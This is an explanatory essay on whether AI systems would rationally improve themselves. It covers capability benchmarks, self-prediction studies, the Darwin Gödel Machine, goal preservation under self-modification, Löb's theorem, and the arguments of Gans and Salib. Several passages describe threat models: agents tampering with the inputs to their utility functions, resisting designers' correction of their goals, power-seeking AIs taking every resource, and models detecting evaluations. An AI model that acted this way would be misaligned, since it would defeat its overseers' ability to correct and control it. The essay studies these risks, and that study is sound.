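The scale's zero and unit are arbitrary, because the predictions stay the same if we add the same amount to every capability and difficulty, or if we double them all and halve the slopes. Ho and colleagues therefore fixed the scale by giving one benchmark, WinoGrande, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. Saying that GPT-5 is 1.66 times as capable as GPT-4 would be meaningless, because adding 10 to every figure would change that ratio to 1.09. Differences in capability can be compared within the model. The step from GPT-4 to a version of OpenAI's o1-mini was about half as large as the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5, wherever we put the zero. A system that maximised its expected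 capability would need only these differences, but they depend on the assumption of an S-shaped curve.

The single scale accounted for an average of 71% of the variation in scores on benchmarks with more than 25 results. It also agreed closely with the length of the tasks that models can complete in METR's tests. But Ho and colleagues acknowledge that no single number can fully describe what a model can do. Anthropic's Claude models tended to do better than predicted on a programming benchmark and worse on one that involved images, while Google's Gemini models showed the opposite pattern. Greg Burnham at Epoch found that two numbers explained most of the variation. The first was roughly general capability, and he called the second "Claudiness", a combination of strong programming with weak vision and mathematics.

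The estimates also depend on which tests people happen to have run. Splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight, and models that did well on it would tend to move up the scale without having changed.

### Adding up ten abilities

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks and colleagues, 2025) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as an AI that can match or exceed the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It takes ten areas of ability from a leading theory of human intelligence, scores each out of 10, and adds up the scores.

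| Area | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

Critics object to adding up scores for different abilities. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, points out that a system with 90% for speed earns 9 points even if it can't store any new long-term memories, and doubts that such a system would be generally intelligent. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) similarly objects that excellence in one area can hide a complete lack of ability in another.

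If this score were a system's objective, the formula used to calculate it would determine which upgrades the system had reason to make. With a simple total, a point for speed is worth as much as a point for storing memories, so the system could start wherever progress was easiest. A geometric mean instead multiplies the ten scores together and takes the tenth root. Both models would then score 0, because each has a 0 for storing memories. GPT-5 could improve its vision, hearing and reasoning to the maximum and still score 0, so a system that maximised the geometric mean would have to start with its memory.

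### A general factor in AI results

Researchers can look for a general factor in benchmark results instead of choosing weights in advance. They treat each model as a person and each benchmark as a test. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) describes this analogy as mathematical rather than cognitive. The calculation separates what the benchmarks have in common from what is specific to each, and doesn't assume that models think as people do.

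Early results varied. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reviews a 2023 analysis that found several factors in the results of 29 models. The largest, "Comprehension", accounted for only a third of the variation the benchmarks shared. Ilić and Gignac (2024) found a factor that mattered for every benchmark, which they called "Artificial General Ability". More recently, *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed ten widely used benchmarks and found one factor, while *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* found a dominant factor in a set of five benchmarks.

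| Analysis | Models | Variation due to the largest factor |
|---|---|---|
| The 2023 analysis | 29 | 33% of shared variation |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 66% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation* | 156 | 75% |
| *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* | 19 | 90% |

The figures are not directly comparable because the analyses used different models, benchmarks and methods. Still, the last three are higher than the usual range for people.

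Even a large factor leaves out more than these percentages suggest, because they are based on squared differences. If one factor accounts for 75% of the variation, the typical error in using it to predict a model's benchmark score is still half what it would be if we guessed the average. At 90%, the error is still about a third.

The choice of benchmarks matters too. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation* presents its result partly as a warning that many popular benchmarks measure the same thing. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* reports a correlation of only 0.04 between HumanEval, a programming benchmark, and MMLU-Pro, a test of difficult general knowledge. MMLU-Pro was not among the five benchmarks behind that paper's 90% figure.

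A more basic limitation is that these analyses compare different systems, while self-improvement changes a single system. Taller adults tend to weigh more, but gaining weight doesn't make an adult taller. Larger models may be better at almost everything because their developers used more data and computing power. In the 2023 analysis, Comprehension had a correlation of 0.70 with the logarithm of a model's size. A system that retrained itself to play better chess wouldn't necessarily get better at translation, and might even get worse at it.

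### An upgrade that helps one ability and harms another

Suppose that a system has only two abilities, search and language, and can make an upgrade with the following effects.

| | Search | Language | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the upgrade | 60 | 40 | 50 |
| After the upgrade | 50 | 70 | 60 |

The average rises from 50 to 60, so the successor is more intelligent if the average is used as an intelligence score. But a chess robot whose wins depend only on search should refuse the upgrade, even if it is free, while a translation system that depends only on language should accept it. Each system can decide rationally without knowing whether the upgrade would make it more intelligent overall.

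The average gives the two abilities equal weight, but we could choose other weights. If search has a weight of *w* and language has a weight of 1 − *w*, the upgrade changes the score by

−10*w* + 30(1 − *w*) = 30 − 40*w*.

The score goes up if the weight *w* is less than three-quarters and down if it is more. Without some reason to prefer one weight to another, there is no fact about whether the successor is more intelligent.

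Some upgrades avoid this problem. If search rose from 60 to 65 and language from 40 to 45, the successor would be better on any choice of weights. So we can call one system more intelligent than another, without using a single number, whenever it is better in at least one ability and worse in none. This rule covers fewer cases as the number of abilities grows. If an upgrade were equally likely to raise or lower each ability, independently of the others, it would raise both of two abilities a quarter of the time, but all of ten abilities about one time in a thousand. Real upgrades may do much better, since a change such as faster hardware could help with nearly every task.

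The argument doesn't require intelligence to be a single number if intelligence is treated as a means to something else. The chess robot needs only its expected number of wins, and it has reason to improve whichever abilities win games. Good's idea of a chain of ever better machines doesn't require a general score either, as long as each machine is better than the last at designing machines.

Without a common scale, however, the conclusion that almost all systems would seek greater intelligence becomes weaker. The argument then shows only that a system has reason to improve the abilities its goal depends on, when the benefits outweigh the drawbacks. A chess robot and a translation system might both improve themselves without making any of the same upgrades. For systems with different goals to have reason to make the same upgrade, it has to help with many kinds of task. This requirement is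 easy to miss if one assumes a single scale, as sceptics sometimes do too. Salib, for example, makes this assumption in comparing systems by their capability.

The version in which the objective is an intelligence score does need a number, though the number needn't be a true measure of intelligence. The designers' choices then determine what counts as an improvement. Leaving aside gaming of the score, a system that maximises the plain average in the table should accept the upgrade, while one whose designers gave search a weight of 80% should refuse it.

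## Whether a system can know its own level of intelligence

A system may have a perfectly clear measure of ability and still not know how it would score. The fifth premise is that a system considering an upgrade can tell where it stands and whether the change would help. Four kinds of knowledge could matter here:

- that it is an AI system, with code and hardware that it could change;
- how likely it is to succeed at a particular task;
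- its overall score on some measure of intelligence;
- what effect a proposed change would have.

The argument depends mainly on knowing how a change would affect the objective. The chess robot with time for 1,000 games should attempt its rewrite because 585 expected wins are more than 500. It doesn't need to know how intelligent it is, or even to have accurate figures for its win rates. If it overestimated all its win rates by a fifth, it would think it wins 60% of its games instead of 50%, and would win 96% after a successful rewrite instead of 80%. It would then expect 600 wins without the rewrite and 702 with it, so it would still make the right choice.

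Writing a better algorithm is itself a task, so the robot needs some idea of its chance of success. With the original figures, the rewrite is worth attempting if that chance is above about 19%. If the robot puts it at 50% when it is really 10%, it will attempt the rewrite and win 477 games on average, 23 fewer than if it had left its program alone.

The overall score matters only to a system whose objective is that score, and even that system mostly needs to know how much a change would add. Knowing that it is an AI system mainly helps a system find options. The robot has to know that a certain file determines its moves and that it can edit the file, but it could know both without knowing what an AI system is. Current systems seem to know a good deal about being AI systems anyway. *‘I think you’re testing me’* (Nolan, 2025) reported that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 could tell when safety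 researchers were evaluating it.

### Predicting success at a task

Calibration is the match between a system's stated confidence and how often it is right. If a well-calibrated system gives itself a 70% chance at each of many tasks, it succeeds at about 70% of them. Calibration isn't enough for choosing between tasks, though. A system that can do half of all tasks, and gives itself a 50% chance at every one, is perfectly calibrated but can't tell which to attempt. Researchers therefore also measure discrimination, which is how often a system is more confident about a task it can do than about one it can't. Guessing would give 50%, and perfect discrimination 100%.

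In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues describe experiments at Anthropic on language models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. They collected 30 answers from a model to each of many trivia questions and calculated the fraction that were right. They then trained the model to predict that fraction from the question alone. For an obscure question about a rodeo hall of fame, the largest model predicted an 18% chance that it would answer correctly. When the researchers supplied an encyclopedia article containing the answer, the prediction rose to 78%.

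The table shows discrimination for two versions of the largest model. One was trained to predict its success on trivia alone, and the other on trivia, arithmetic, story completion and programming. Neither was trained on the mathematical word problems.

| Task | Trained on trivia | Trained on four kinds of task |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 86% | 87% |
| Arithmetic | 93% | 99% |
| Story completion | 61% | 85% |
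| Programming | 69% | 88% |
| Word problems | 62% | 75% |

The models were often badly calibrated on unfamiliar tasks, and mostly underconfident. Larger models did better on both measures.

Some of this may be knowledge about questions rather than self-knowledge, since a question that is hard for one model is usually hard for others. To separate the two, Kadavath and colleagues compared two models of the same size with different training data. Model A's average confidence was 46% on questions that only A could answer and 41% on questions that only model B could answer. B's average was 48% on the questions only B could answer and 41% on those only A could. So each model knew something about itself, but not much. This matters for upgrades because changing the system doesn't change how hard a task is in itself, so a system that knows only which tasks are hard can't tell which of two versions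 of itself would do better at them.

Other researchers found a similar mixture of ability and limits. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Yin, Sun and colleagues (2023) tested 20 models and found some self-knowledge, but people were considerably better at recognising the limits of what they knew. In *Do Large Language Models Know How Much They Know?*, Prato, Huang and colleagues (2025) asked models to list everything they knew about particular topics. All the models they tested showed some understanding of how much they knew about a topic, once they were large enough.

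Predicting whether a piece of code will work is closer to what a self-improving system would have to do. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) reports three experiments on such predictions.

In one study, models estimated their chance of success at each of 1,140 short programming tasks before attempting it. Every model's average estimate, which amounts to a prediction of its overall score, was too high. Most models were still better than chance at telling the tasks they would solve from those they would fail. Among Anthropic's Claude models, the more capable ones were less overconfident, but OpenAI's GPT models and Meta's Llama models showed no such trend.

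In another experiment, each model received nine offers of work in turn. It could decline an offer, or accept and gain $1 for success or lose $1 for failure. The researchers chose tasks so that the model could do half of them, so accepting every offer would earn nothing on average, while accepting only the tasks it could do would earn $4.50. By the fifth offer, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had learned to accept only about half, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 kept accepting nearly as many as before and roughly broke even. Claude had mainly become more cautious and was hardly better at telling which tasks it could do.

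The models in this experiment chose roughly as expected-utility maximisation recommends, given the probabilities of success they stated. But those probabilities were too high, so their choices were worse than they could have been. A system deciding whether to upgrade itself could make the same mistake, calculating correctly from a far too optimistic estimate of its own chance of success.

The remaining experiment used longer programming tasks and asked ten models for a new estimate after every step. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o, the weakest of the ten, became substantially less overconfident. Barkan and colleagues had expected the estimates to improve during the tasks. Models that reason at length before answering did no better than the others.

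The evidence on whether self-prediction improves with capability is mixed. It improved with size in the models Kadavath and colleagues tested, which all came from one family with the same design. In the later study by Barkan and colleagues, which compared models across developers, more capable models often predicted no better. The newest models in that study were GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and Barkan and colleagues warn that calibration could improve rapidly in later models.

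### Looking inside

A system might also try to learn about itself by examining its own workings. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Anthropic, October 2025) describes experiments on whether language models can do this. It is hard to find out by asking them, because a model that has learned from human writing can describe its thoughts convincingly without examining anything. Its answer may even be correct, as when a model calls itself a transformer-based language model just because its developers trained it to.

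The researchers therefore altered a model's internal activity and checked whether its reports changed. They recorded the model's activity when they asked it about a certain word, and subtracted its average activity for other words. They added the result to the model's activity while asking whether it noticed an injected thought. At the best setting, Claude Opus 4.1 noticed the thought and named the right concept in about 20% of trials. In 100 trials without an injection, it never claimed to notice one. The same injections didn't make it more likely to answer yes to unrelated questions, so they weren't simply making it more agreeable.

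Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable models in the study, did best. Among the rest, performance didn't closely follow capability, and the assistant training that comes after learning to predict text made a large difference. Models without it claimed to notice an injected thought about as often when there was none as they correctly identified one when there was. Axios' *Anthropic says its Claude models show signs of introspection* (2025) reports that Lindsey, whose team did the work, avoids the term "self-awareness", and that Anthropic has no results showing its models are becoming self-aware.

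A chess robot could not use any of this to decide whether to rewrite its algorithm. Even a model that noticed every injected concept could misjudge how often its programs work, and a robot could learn its win rate from a record of its games without ever examining its own workings.

### Does a system need to know its goals?

Salib thinks that deliberate self-improvement requires a system to know what its goals are. An agent unaware of them, he writes, "knows of no dimension along which to improve itself". He adds that an agent can't understand much about improvement unless it sees that a more capable agent might reach its goals in unexpected ways. This supports his main argument, because a system that understands this could also see the danger of a successor with different goals.

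He is right that a system needs some standard for judging one change better than another. But someone else can supply that standard, for instance by giving the system a test and telling it to raise the score, so it doesn't have to come from the system's knowledge of its own goals.

Salib accepts that outside selection could improve a system by chance, though he expects this to be less reliable than deliberate research. In a footnote, he sets aside narrow tools that people might use to improve AI, because the classic argument is about rational agents working towards their goals. With these exceptions, the claim is reasonable, but it covers only systems that set out to improve themselves for their own ends, and a system that doesn't know its own level of intelligence could still become more capable.

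### Improvement by trial

A system can improve without estimating its own ability if it makes a change, tests the result, and keeps whichever version scores higher. A chess robot could alter one setting in its search algorithm, play the new version against the old, and keep the winner. It wouldn't need to predict whether the change would help or understand why it did.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues built a system that improves a programming agent in this way (*Darwin Gödel Machine*, 2025). It is named after the Gödel machine, an earlier theoretical design that would rewrite itself only after proving that the change was beneficial. Zhang and colleagues consider such proofs impossible in practice for most changes, so they used tests instead.

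The agent consists of a language model and a Python program that determines which tools the model has and how it works through a task. The agent can rewrite the program, but the language model itself stays the same. The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) begins with an archive containing a single simple agent, which can run commands and edit files. It then repeats these steps:

1. It selects a parent from the archive. Agents with high scores and few offspring are more likely to be parents, but every agent has some chance.
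2. The parent reads the records of its own attempts at the test tasks and proposes a new feature.
3. The parent writes that feature into its code, which produces a new agent.
4. The DGM tests the new agent on 10 programming tasks, and on more if it does well enough.
5. If the new agent runs and can still edit code, the DGM adds it to the archive, even if it scored lower than its parent. Otherwise the DGM discards it.

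The researchers ran 80 rounds on each of two benchmarks. SWE-bench consists of problems in existing Python software, and Polyglot has tasks in several programming languages. They also tried versions of the DGM with some part missing. These are the best scores:

| Method | SWE-bench | Polyglot, 50 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full DGM | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| The highest scorer is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
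| The starting agent makes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Only the latest working agent survives | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The score on the full Polyglot benchmark rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The improvements included a tool for viewing selected lines of a file, and a routine that made several attempts at a task and asked a language model to choose the best.

The DGM did worse when the starting agent made every change, which suggests that the improved agents were also better at making improvements. The archive also helped. Two agents in the line that led to the best SWE-bench result scored lower than their parents, and always building on the highest scorer could have ended that line.

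Zhang and colleagues chose both benchmarks and fixed the rules for selecting parents and keeping agents, which the DGM can't change. The agents found ways to become better programmers, but they didn't choose that goal. Salib could therefore treat the DGM as a tool for improving AI and not as a counterexample. Three runs on Polyglot gave an average score of 40.7%, with a standard deviation of only 2.3 points, so the results were not a fluke. Nor were the changes random, since a language model that already knew a great deal about programming proposed them after studying past failures. It needed information about which tasks had failed, which was available in the records.

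A run of the method on SWE-bench takes about two weeks, and only about half of the new agents could still edit code. The method assumes that an agent which does better on programming tasks will be better at improving itself. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, that guides its search by a measure of an agent's whole line of descendants instead of the agent's score alone. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes later systems, including Hyperagents, that can also edit the procedure by which they modify themselves.

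### How much testing a change needs

Trial replaces self-knowledge with measurement, and measuring a small improvement takes a lot of tests. Suppose that the present version of a system passes 70% of 500 tasks, and a changed version passes 72% of another 500. Each result partly depends on luck. The standard error, which is the typical size of the error that luck introduces into the difference, is

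√(0.70 × 0.30 / 500 + 0.72 × 0.28 / 500) ≈ 0.029, or 2.9 percentage points.

The apparent gain of 2 points is smaller than its standard error. If the change had no effect, a gain at least this large would still appear about a quarter of the time. Researchers often want a difference of at least two standard errors before treating it as real. For a 2-point gain, the standard error would have to fall to 1 point, which takes about 4,100 tasks per version. A chess robot with time for only 1,000 more games couldn't run such a test unless it could play practice games much faster than real ones.

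Giving both versions the same tasks can reduce the noise, because tasks on which they get the same result no longer add to it. Suppose the new version passes 6% of tasks that the old one fails, and fails 4% that the old one passes. The gain is still 2 points, but the standard error falls to 1.4 points with 500 tasks and to 1 point with about 1,000.

A system that maximises expected utility can act on a difference smaller than two standard errors. If it had no prior view about the change, the original result of 72% against 70% would make it about 76% likely that the new version is better. That is enough reason to switch if switching takes no resources and a mistake is no worse than a missed improvement, but not if the change is irreversible and could do serious damage. Noise therefore makes improvement by trial slower and less certain, but doesn't prevent it.

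Testing many changes makes it harder for a system to tell whether any of them improved it. Suppose a system that passes 70% of tasks tests 20 changes on 500 tasks each, and none of them has any effect. The best of the 20 will still score about 74% on average, by luck. To find out whether that change is an improvement, the system has to test it again on new tasks.

Something like this may have happened with the DGM. Its best Polyglot agent scored 38.0% on the 50 tasks used in the search but 30.7% on the full benchmark, while the starting agent scored about 14% on both. The best agent may have done better on the 50 tasks by luck, or because it had adapted to them. Zhang and colleagues tested the most promising SWE-bench agents on up to 200 tasks because they knew scores from smaller sets were noisy.

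The main gains are too large to be noise. Even if the SWE-bench scores of 20% and 50% had each come from only 60 tasks, the standard error of the 30-point difference would be about 8 points. Some smaller results are much less certain. When the researchers put Claude 3.5 Sonnet into the best Polyglot agent, it scored 33.3%, compared with 32.0% for the starting agent with the same model. They take this as a sign that the improvements carry over to other models, but each agent would have to be tested on about 10,400 independent tasks for a gain that small to reach two standard errors.

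### Tests that a system marks itself

More tasks won't help if the system can't recognise a correct answer. Suppose a chess program finds the best move in 70 of 100 positions, and its successor finds it in the same 70 and in 20 others. The original marks a move as correct only if it would have chosen the same one. It would refuse the upgrade because it gives itself 100 and its successor at most 80, counting the 20 better moves as mistakes.

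Even an accurate marker can miss an improvement if the tests are too easy. A system that tests itself only on problems it can already solve scores 100% before the change, so no successor can score higher.

Kadavath and colleagues asked language models to judge whether answers were correct, including answers the models had produced themselves. Models of every size were better at telling right answers from wrong ones when the answers came from smaller models. They also tended to rate their own answers as more plausible. A system may therefore be worse at judging its successor's answers than its own earlier ones.

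A system can assess a successor more capable than itself where checking an answer takes less ability than finding it. A program that can't factorise a large number can still check proposed factors by multiplying them together. A chess program can play a match against its successor and count the wins without understanding the successor's moves. In the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) experiments, the benchmarks' own tests determined whether each piece of code worked, so no agent had to rely on its own judgement of its successor.

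Such checks cover only some abilities. A system whose objective is a broad intelligence score might also have to judge whether a successor writes better history or asks more fruitful scientific questions, and it can't test either by playing a match. It could ask people to judge, but they would have the same difficulty where the successor's work is beyond them too.

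## Whether the improved system would keep the original goal

The argument for self-improvement also requires that the improved system keep the original goal. A successor with a different goal could outperform the original system at every task and still be worthless to it.

A system that maximises an objective has a reason to preserve that objective, because it judges any change by the goal it has now. In *Friendly Artificial Intelligence*, Tegmark (2014) asks whether you would choose a brain implant that raised your IQ if you knew it would make you want to kill your loved ones. You might be content afterwards, but you have to decide while you still love them. Similarly, the chess robot would give no value to an upgrade that changed its goal to winning at draughts, because its goal would still be to win at chess when it judged the upgrade.

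This gives the robot a reason to try to keep its goal, but it doesn't show that the robot would succeed. Some maximisers, depending on how they are built, would not even try.

### Three ways to value the future

Everitt and colleagues worked out which agents would accept harmful changes to themselves. At each step, their agent chooses an ordinary action and can also replace either its policy, the rule by which it will choose later actions, or its utility function. They compare three ways for the agent to calculate the value of a choice:

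- A **hedonistic** agent judges each future step by the utility function it will have at that step.
- An **ignorant** agent judges the future by its present utility function, but predicts its later actions as if it had not modified itself.
- A **realistic** agent also uses its present utility function, and predicts what its modified self would actually do.

In one of their examples, a chess-playing agent finds a bug in its text interface that lets it replace its utility function with one that always returns the maximum. Suppose the agent has 100 games left and would win half of them with its original function. After the replacement, it would have no reason to prefer one move to another and would win none.

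| Agent | Value it gives to leaving itself alone | Value it gives to the replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 50 | 100 |
| Ignorant | 50 | 50 |
| Realistic | 50 | 0 |

The hedonistic agent replaces its utility function. The ignorant agent is indifferent, so it might do so by accident. Only the realistic agent has a reason to refuse. Everitt and colleagues prove that if a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later adopts will choose actions that are just as good by its original utility function. It may still modify itself, for example to do the same things with less computation.

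The proof assumes that the agent knows exactly how each modification would affect it, that modifications don't directly affect its surroundings, and that the utility function neither rewards nor punishes the modifications themselves. Even a realistic agent might tamper with the program that reports the state of the chessboard, because that changes the input to its utility function, not the function itself. And if the designers gave it the wrong utility function, it would resist their attempts to correct that function.

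The theorem shows how a perfect reasoner would avoid making itself worse. But an agent with an optimal policy has no bad decisions to improve, so the systems with the most to gain from an upgrade are imperfect reasoners.

### How small errors can grow

Imperfect reasoners can do much worse. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, study agents whose choices can fall short of the best available by up to a small amount ε. The agents can earn between 0 and 1 at each step, and discount each later step by a factor γ. After *t* steps in which it could modify itself, such an agent may have lost as much as

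min(ε / γ^(*t*−1), 1 / (1 − γ))

of the value it could still have obtained by its original goal.

Suppose the discount factor γ is 0.9, so that the largest discounted total an agent can expect is 10, and its margin of error ε is 0.01. If a modification would ruin everything from 66 steps ahead, discounting shrinks the loss to 10 × 0.9^66 today, or a little under 0.01. This is less than ε, so the agent might accept the modification. After those 66 steps, it faces the loss of all 10.

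Other kinds of error don't accumulate like this. In the same example, an agent that always chooses the action it considers best, but whose utility function is off by up to 0.01 at each step, can lose at most 0.2, however long it runs. Tětek and colleagues find the same stability in agents with slightly wrong beliefs about the world. Such agents do not make changes that they would consider bad.

These are worst cases, and Tětek and colleagues don't claim that every slightly careless agent would do so badly. But the result means we can't infer from the theorem that a realistic agent would be nearly safe from losing its goal just because it reasons nearly perfectly.

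### Proof and Löb's theorem

A system can avoid careless modifications by requiring a proof for each one. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber designed the Gödel machine to rewrite itself only after proving that the rewrite will raise its expected utility.

Proofs about a successor run into a theorem of the logician Martin Löb. It applies to any system of proof at least as powerful as Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers. In the notation of *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020), the theorem is

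if Σ ⊢ (Prov(*X*) → *X*), then Σ ⊢ *X*.

Here Σ is the system, ⊢ means "proves", and Prov(*X*) means that Σ has a proof of *X*. If Σ can prove that *X* is true whenever Σ has a proof of *X*, then Σ can also prove *X*.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff showed in 2013 why this is a problem for self-modification. Suppose the original system and its successor both use Σ, and each takes an action only if Σ proves that the action serves the goal.

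1. Before switching the successor on, the original has to prove that whatever the successor does will be safe.
2. The original knows that the successor will take an action only if Σ proves it safe.
3. The original therefore needs to prove, for every action the successor might take, "if Σ proves that this action is safe, then it is safe".
4. By Löb's theorem, it can prove this only about actions that Σ already proves safe.
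5. If it could prove it about every action, Σ would prove every action safe, including the disastrous ones, and a proof of safety would mean nothing.

To check each of the successor's actions separately, the original system would have to work them all out in advance. But the point of building a more intelligent successor is to find actions the original would not have found.

Löb's theorem can seem perverse, since anyone who relies on a proof system presumably believes what it proves. Its proof uses a sentence that refers to itself. Assume that Σ proves "if *X* is provable, then *X* is true", and let *L* be a sentence equivalent to "if *L* is provable, then *X* is true". If Σ had a proof of *L*, it could check that proof and so prove that *L* is provable. Combining this with *L*, it would prove *X*. This argument can be carried out within Σ, so Σ proves "if *L* is provable, then *X* is provable".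 With the original assumption, that gives "if *L* is provable, then *X* is true", which is equivalent to *L*. So Σ proves *L*, and therefore also proves *X*.

The difficulty is often called the Löbian obstacle. It hinders what LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* calls tiling, in which an agent builds a similar or slightly better version of itself, which builds another, and so on. The obstacle also arises without upgrades. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) points out that an agent of this kind can't even affirm the soundness of the reasoning it used before the modification. An unmodified robot has the same trouble proving that it will act safely tomorrow, so the obstacle doesn't by itself favour staying the same.

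Researchers have proposed several partial solutions. The simplest is to give the successor a weaker proof system, because a stronger system can prove that a weaker one proves only truths. The original could start with the proof system Σ, add the assumption that Σ proves only truths, then add the same assumption about the enlarged system, and continue until it had added ten assumptions. Each successor would give up one assumption, so its logic would be weaker than its predecessor's even if it were better at chess, and the tenth successor would have none of the added assumptions left.

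Another approach is to change the logic. *Paradoxes of rational agency* proposes formal systems that can verify their own soundness. Economists and computer scientists often model agents using standard logics of knowledge and belief. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several of these logics become inconsistent once an agent can form sentences about its own reasoning, and offers two replacements that avoid the problem.

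The most relevant way for an expected-utility maximiser to avoid the obstacle is to stop requiring proof. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) credit Stuart Armstrong with noticing that the obstacle doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities. Armstrong didn't show that such agents would preserve themselves through a series of successors, but Demski and colleagues sketch some first results of that kind.

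A system that can act on probabilities needs only enough confidence in its successor to make the upgrade worthwhile. For the system with 100 hours left, a chance of success above about 0.83 was enough. But the risk accumulates over a long series of upgrades. If each has a 1% chance of corrupting the goal, the chance that the goal survives 70 of them is just under one half.

### Gans's model of a cautious paper-clip maker

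Some successors may be dangerous no matter how carefully the original AI reasons about them. *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (Gans, 2018) uses an economic model in which agents don't trade, and anyone with more power can take the resources of anyone with less. In this model, if a paper-clip-making AI could increase its own power easily enough, it would do so until it could take everything, leaving people with nothing.

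Gans then adds two assumptions:

- An AI can improve itself only by employing other AIs with specialised goals.
- Gaining power requires an AI that specialises in accumulating power.

His Proposition 3 is that, under these assumptions, no AI with another goal will switch on a power-accumulating AI. The paper-clip maker starts with no power. If it switched on a power-accumulating AI, that AI would become stronger and use every available resource to gain more power. The paper-clip maker would then make no paper clips, whereas it could make at least some if it left the other AI off.

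This argument does not apply to all self-improvement. Gans expects the paper-clip maker to switch on research AIs that can find better ways to turn resources into paper clips. The paper-clip maker can control them by withholding resources, and they share its reason for not building a power specialist.

The conclusion also depends on the specialist having the wrong goal. Gans considers whether the paper-clip maker could tell it to gather resources and hand them over, but he thinks it might still keep accumulating power because it could never be sure it had enough. He is less confident about an AI that can improve itself without building a separate specialist. If such an AI could also commit its later self to the original goal, Proposition 3 would no longer apply, and the AI could again have a reason to take everything. Gans says he cannot settle in this paper whether such a commitment is possible.

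### Salib's case against self-improvement

Salib argues that even an AI that alters its own code would find it very hard to commit the improved system to the original goal. People who worry about advanced AI usually argue that a highly capable system could have almost any goal, that most goals would lead it to seek resources and resist being switched off, and that nobody knows how to reliably give it the intended goal (known as alignment). Salib's central point is that these arguments apply equally to an AI considering building a more capable AI.

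Copying the objective into a successor may not preserve the original goal. Suppose the original system's objective counts only the paper clips that system makes. A successor with a copy of that objective would count only its own paper clips, and the two would compete for steel.

The original could avoid this by having both systems maximise one shared count, or by retraining itself so that only one system exists. Salib replies that training a system on an objective doesn't guarantee that the system adopts it as a goal. An AI rewarded in training for making paper clips, which it has always made by bending metal, may come to value bending metal. If it trains a successor on the same objective, that system might discover that casting is faster and come to value casting. The successor would make more paper clips, but the original never valued paper clips for their own sake and would regard the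 successor as a failure.

Researchers have seen this kind of mismatch, called goal misgeneralisation, in simple systems. Salib describes an AI that earned rewards for opening chests, each of which used up one key. During training there were always more chests than keys. In a later setting with twice as many keys as chests, the AI collected every key, including those it could not use.

Salib gives three reasons to expect misgeneralisation in capable systems. Many different goals would produce the same rewards during training, so a system can easily learn the wrong one. Concrete goals, such as eating breakfast, are easier to plan for than abstract ones, such as having many descendants. And developers discard systems that openly pursue the reward signal itself. An AI can't avoid the problem by copying its real goal into the improved system, because that goal is spread across billions of parameters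 that neither people nor the AI knows how to read.

According to Salib, whether a particular AI would refrain from improving itself depends on when it acquires three capabilities: improving itself, recognising the risk from a misaligned successor, and aligning a successor. These capabilities could emerge in six different orders.

| Order of emergence | What the AI does | Danger to people |
|---|---|---|
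| Improvement, risk awareness, alignment | Improves at first, then pauses until it can align a successor | Moderate |
| Improvement, alignment, risk awareness | Improves as far as possible at once | High |
| Risk awareness, improvement, alignment | Waits until it can do both | Low |
| Risk awareness, alignment, improvement | Waits until it can do both | Low |
| Alignment, risk awareness, improvement | Improves as far as possible once it can | High |
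| Alignment, improvement, risk awareness | Improves as far as possible once it can | High |

He thinks it by far most likely that AI systems will recognise the risk of self-improvement before they are able to improve themselves, and will solve alignment last, because easier problems tend to be solved first. To recognise the risk, a system needs to know that it has goals and that a more capable system might have different ones. He believes deliberate self-improvement requires the same knowledge, plus expertise in machine learning. Alignment looks harder still, because few of the many ways to make a system more capable keep its goals intact. Most people can follow the argument that AI might be dangerous, a small number can advance the state of the art, and nobody has solved alignment. In 2024 he wrote that GPT-4 could readily explain the danger but did not yet seem very good at machine-learning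 research.

Salib therefore predicts that progress will level off for a time when AIs reach roughly human ability, "at least if AIs have their way". But people could still push capabilities further themselves. The behaviour of existing systems when given the chance is evidence about his prediction, but his reasoning can also be examined directly.

### Does awareness of the risk lead to a pause?

A system that recognises the risk of upgrading may still have reason to take it. Suppose a system produces one unit an hour and has 200 hours left. As before, an upgrade takes 20 hours and raises output by half, and a successor with the wrong goal would produce nothing of value to the original. If the successor has a 70% chance of keeping the goal, upgrading now has an expected value of 0.7 × 1.5 × 180 = 189 units, less than the 200 the system would produce without upgrading. If the chance is 75%,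 the expected value is 202.5 units, so upgrading at once is better than never upgrading.

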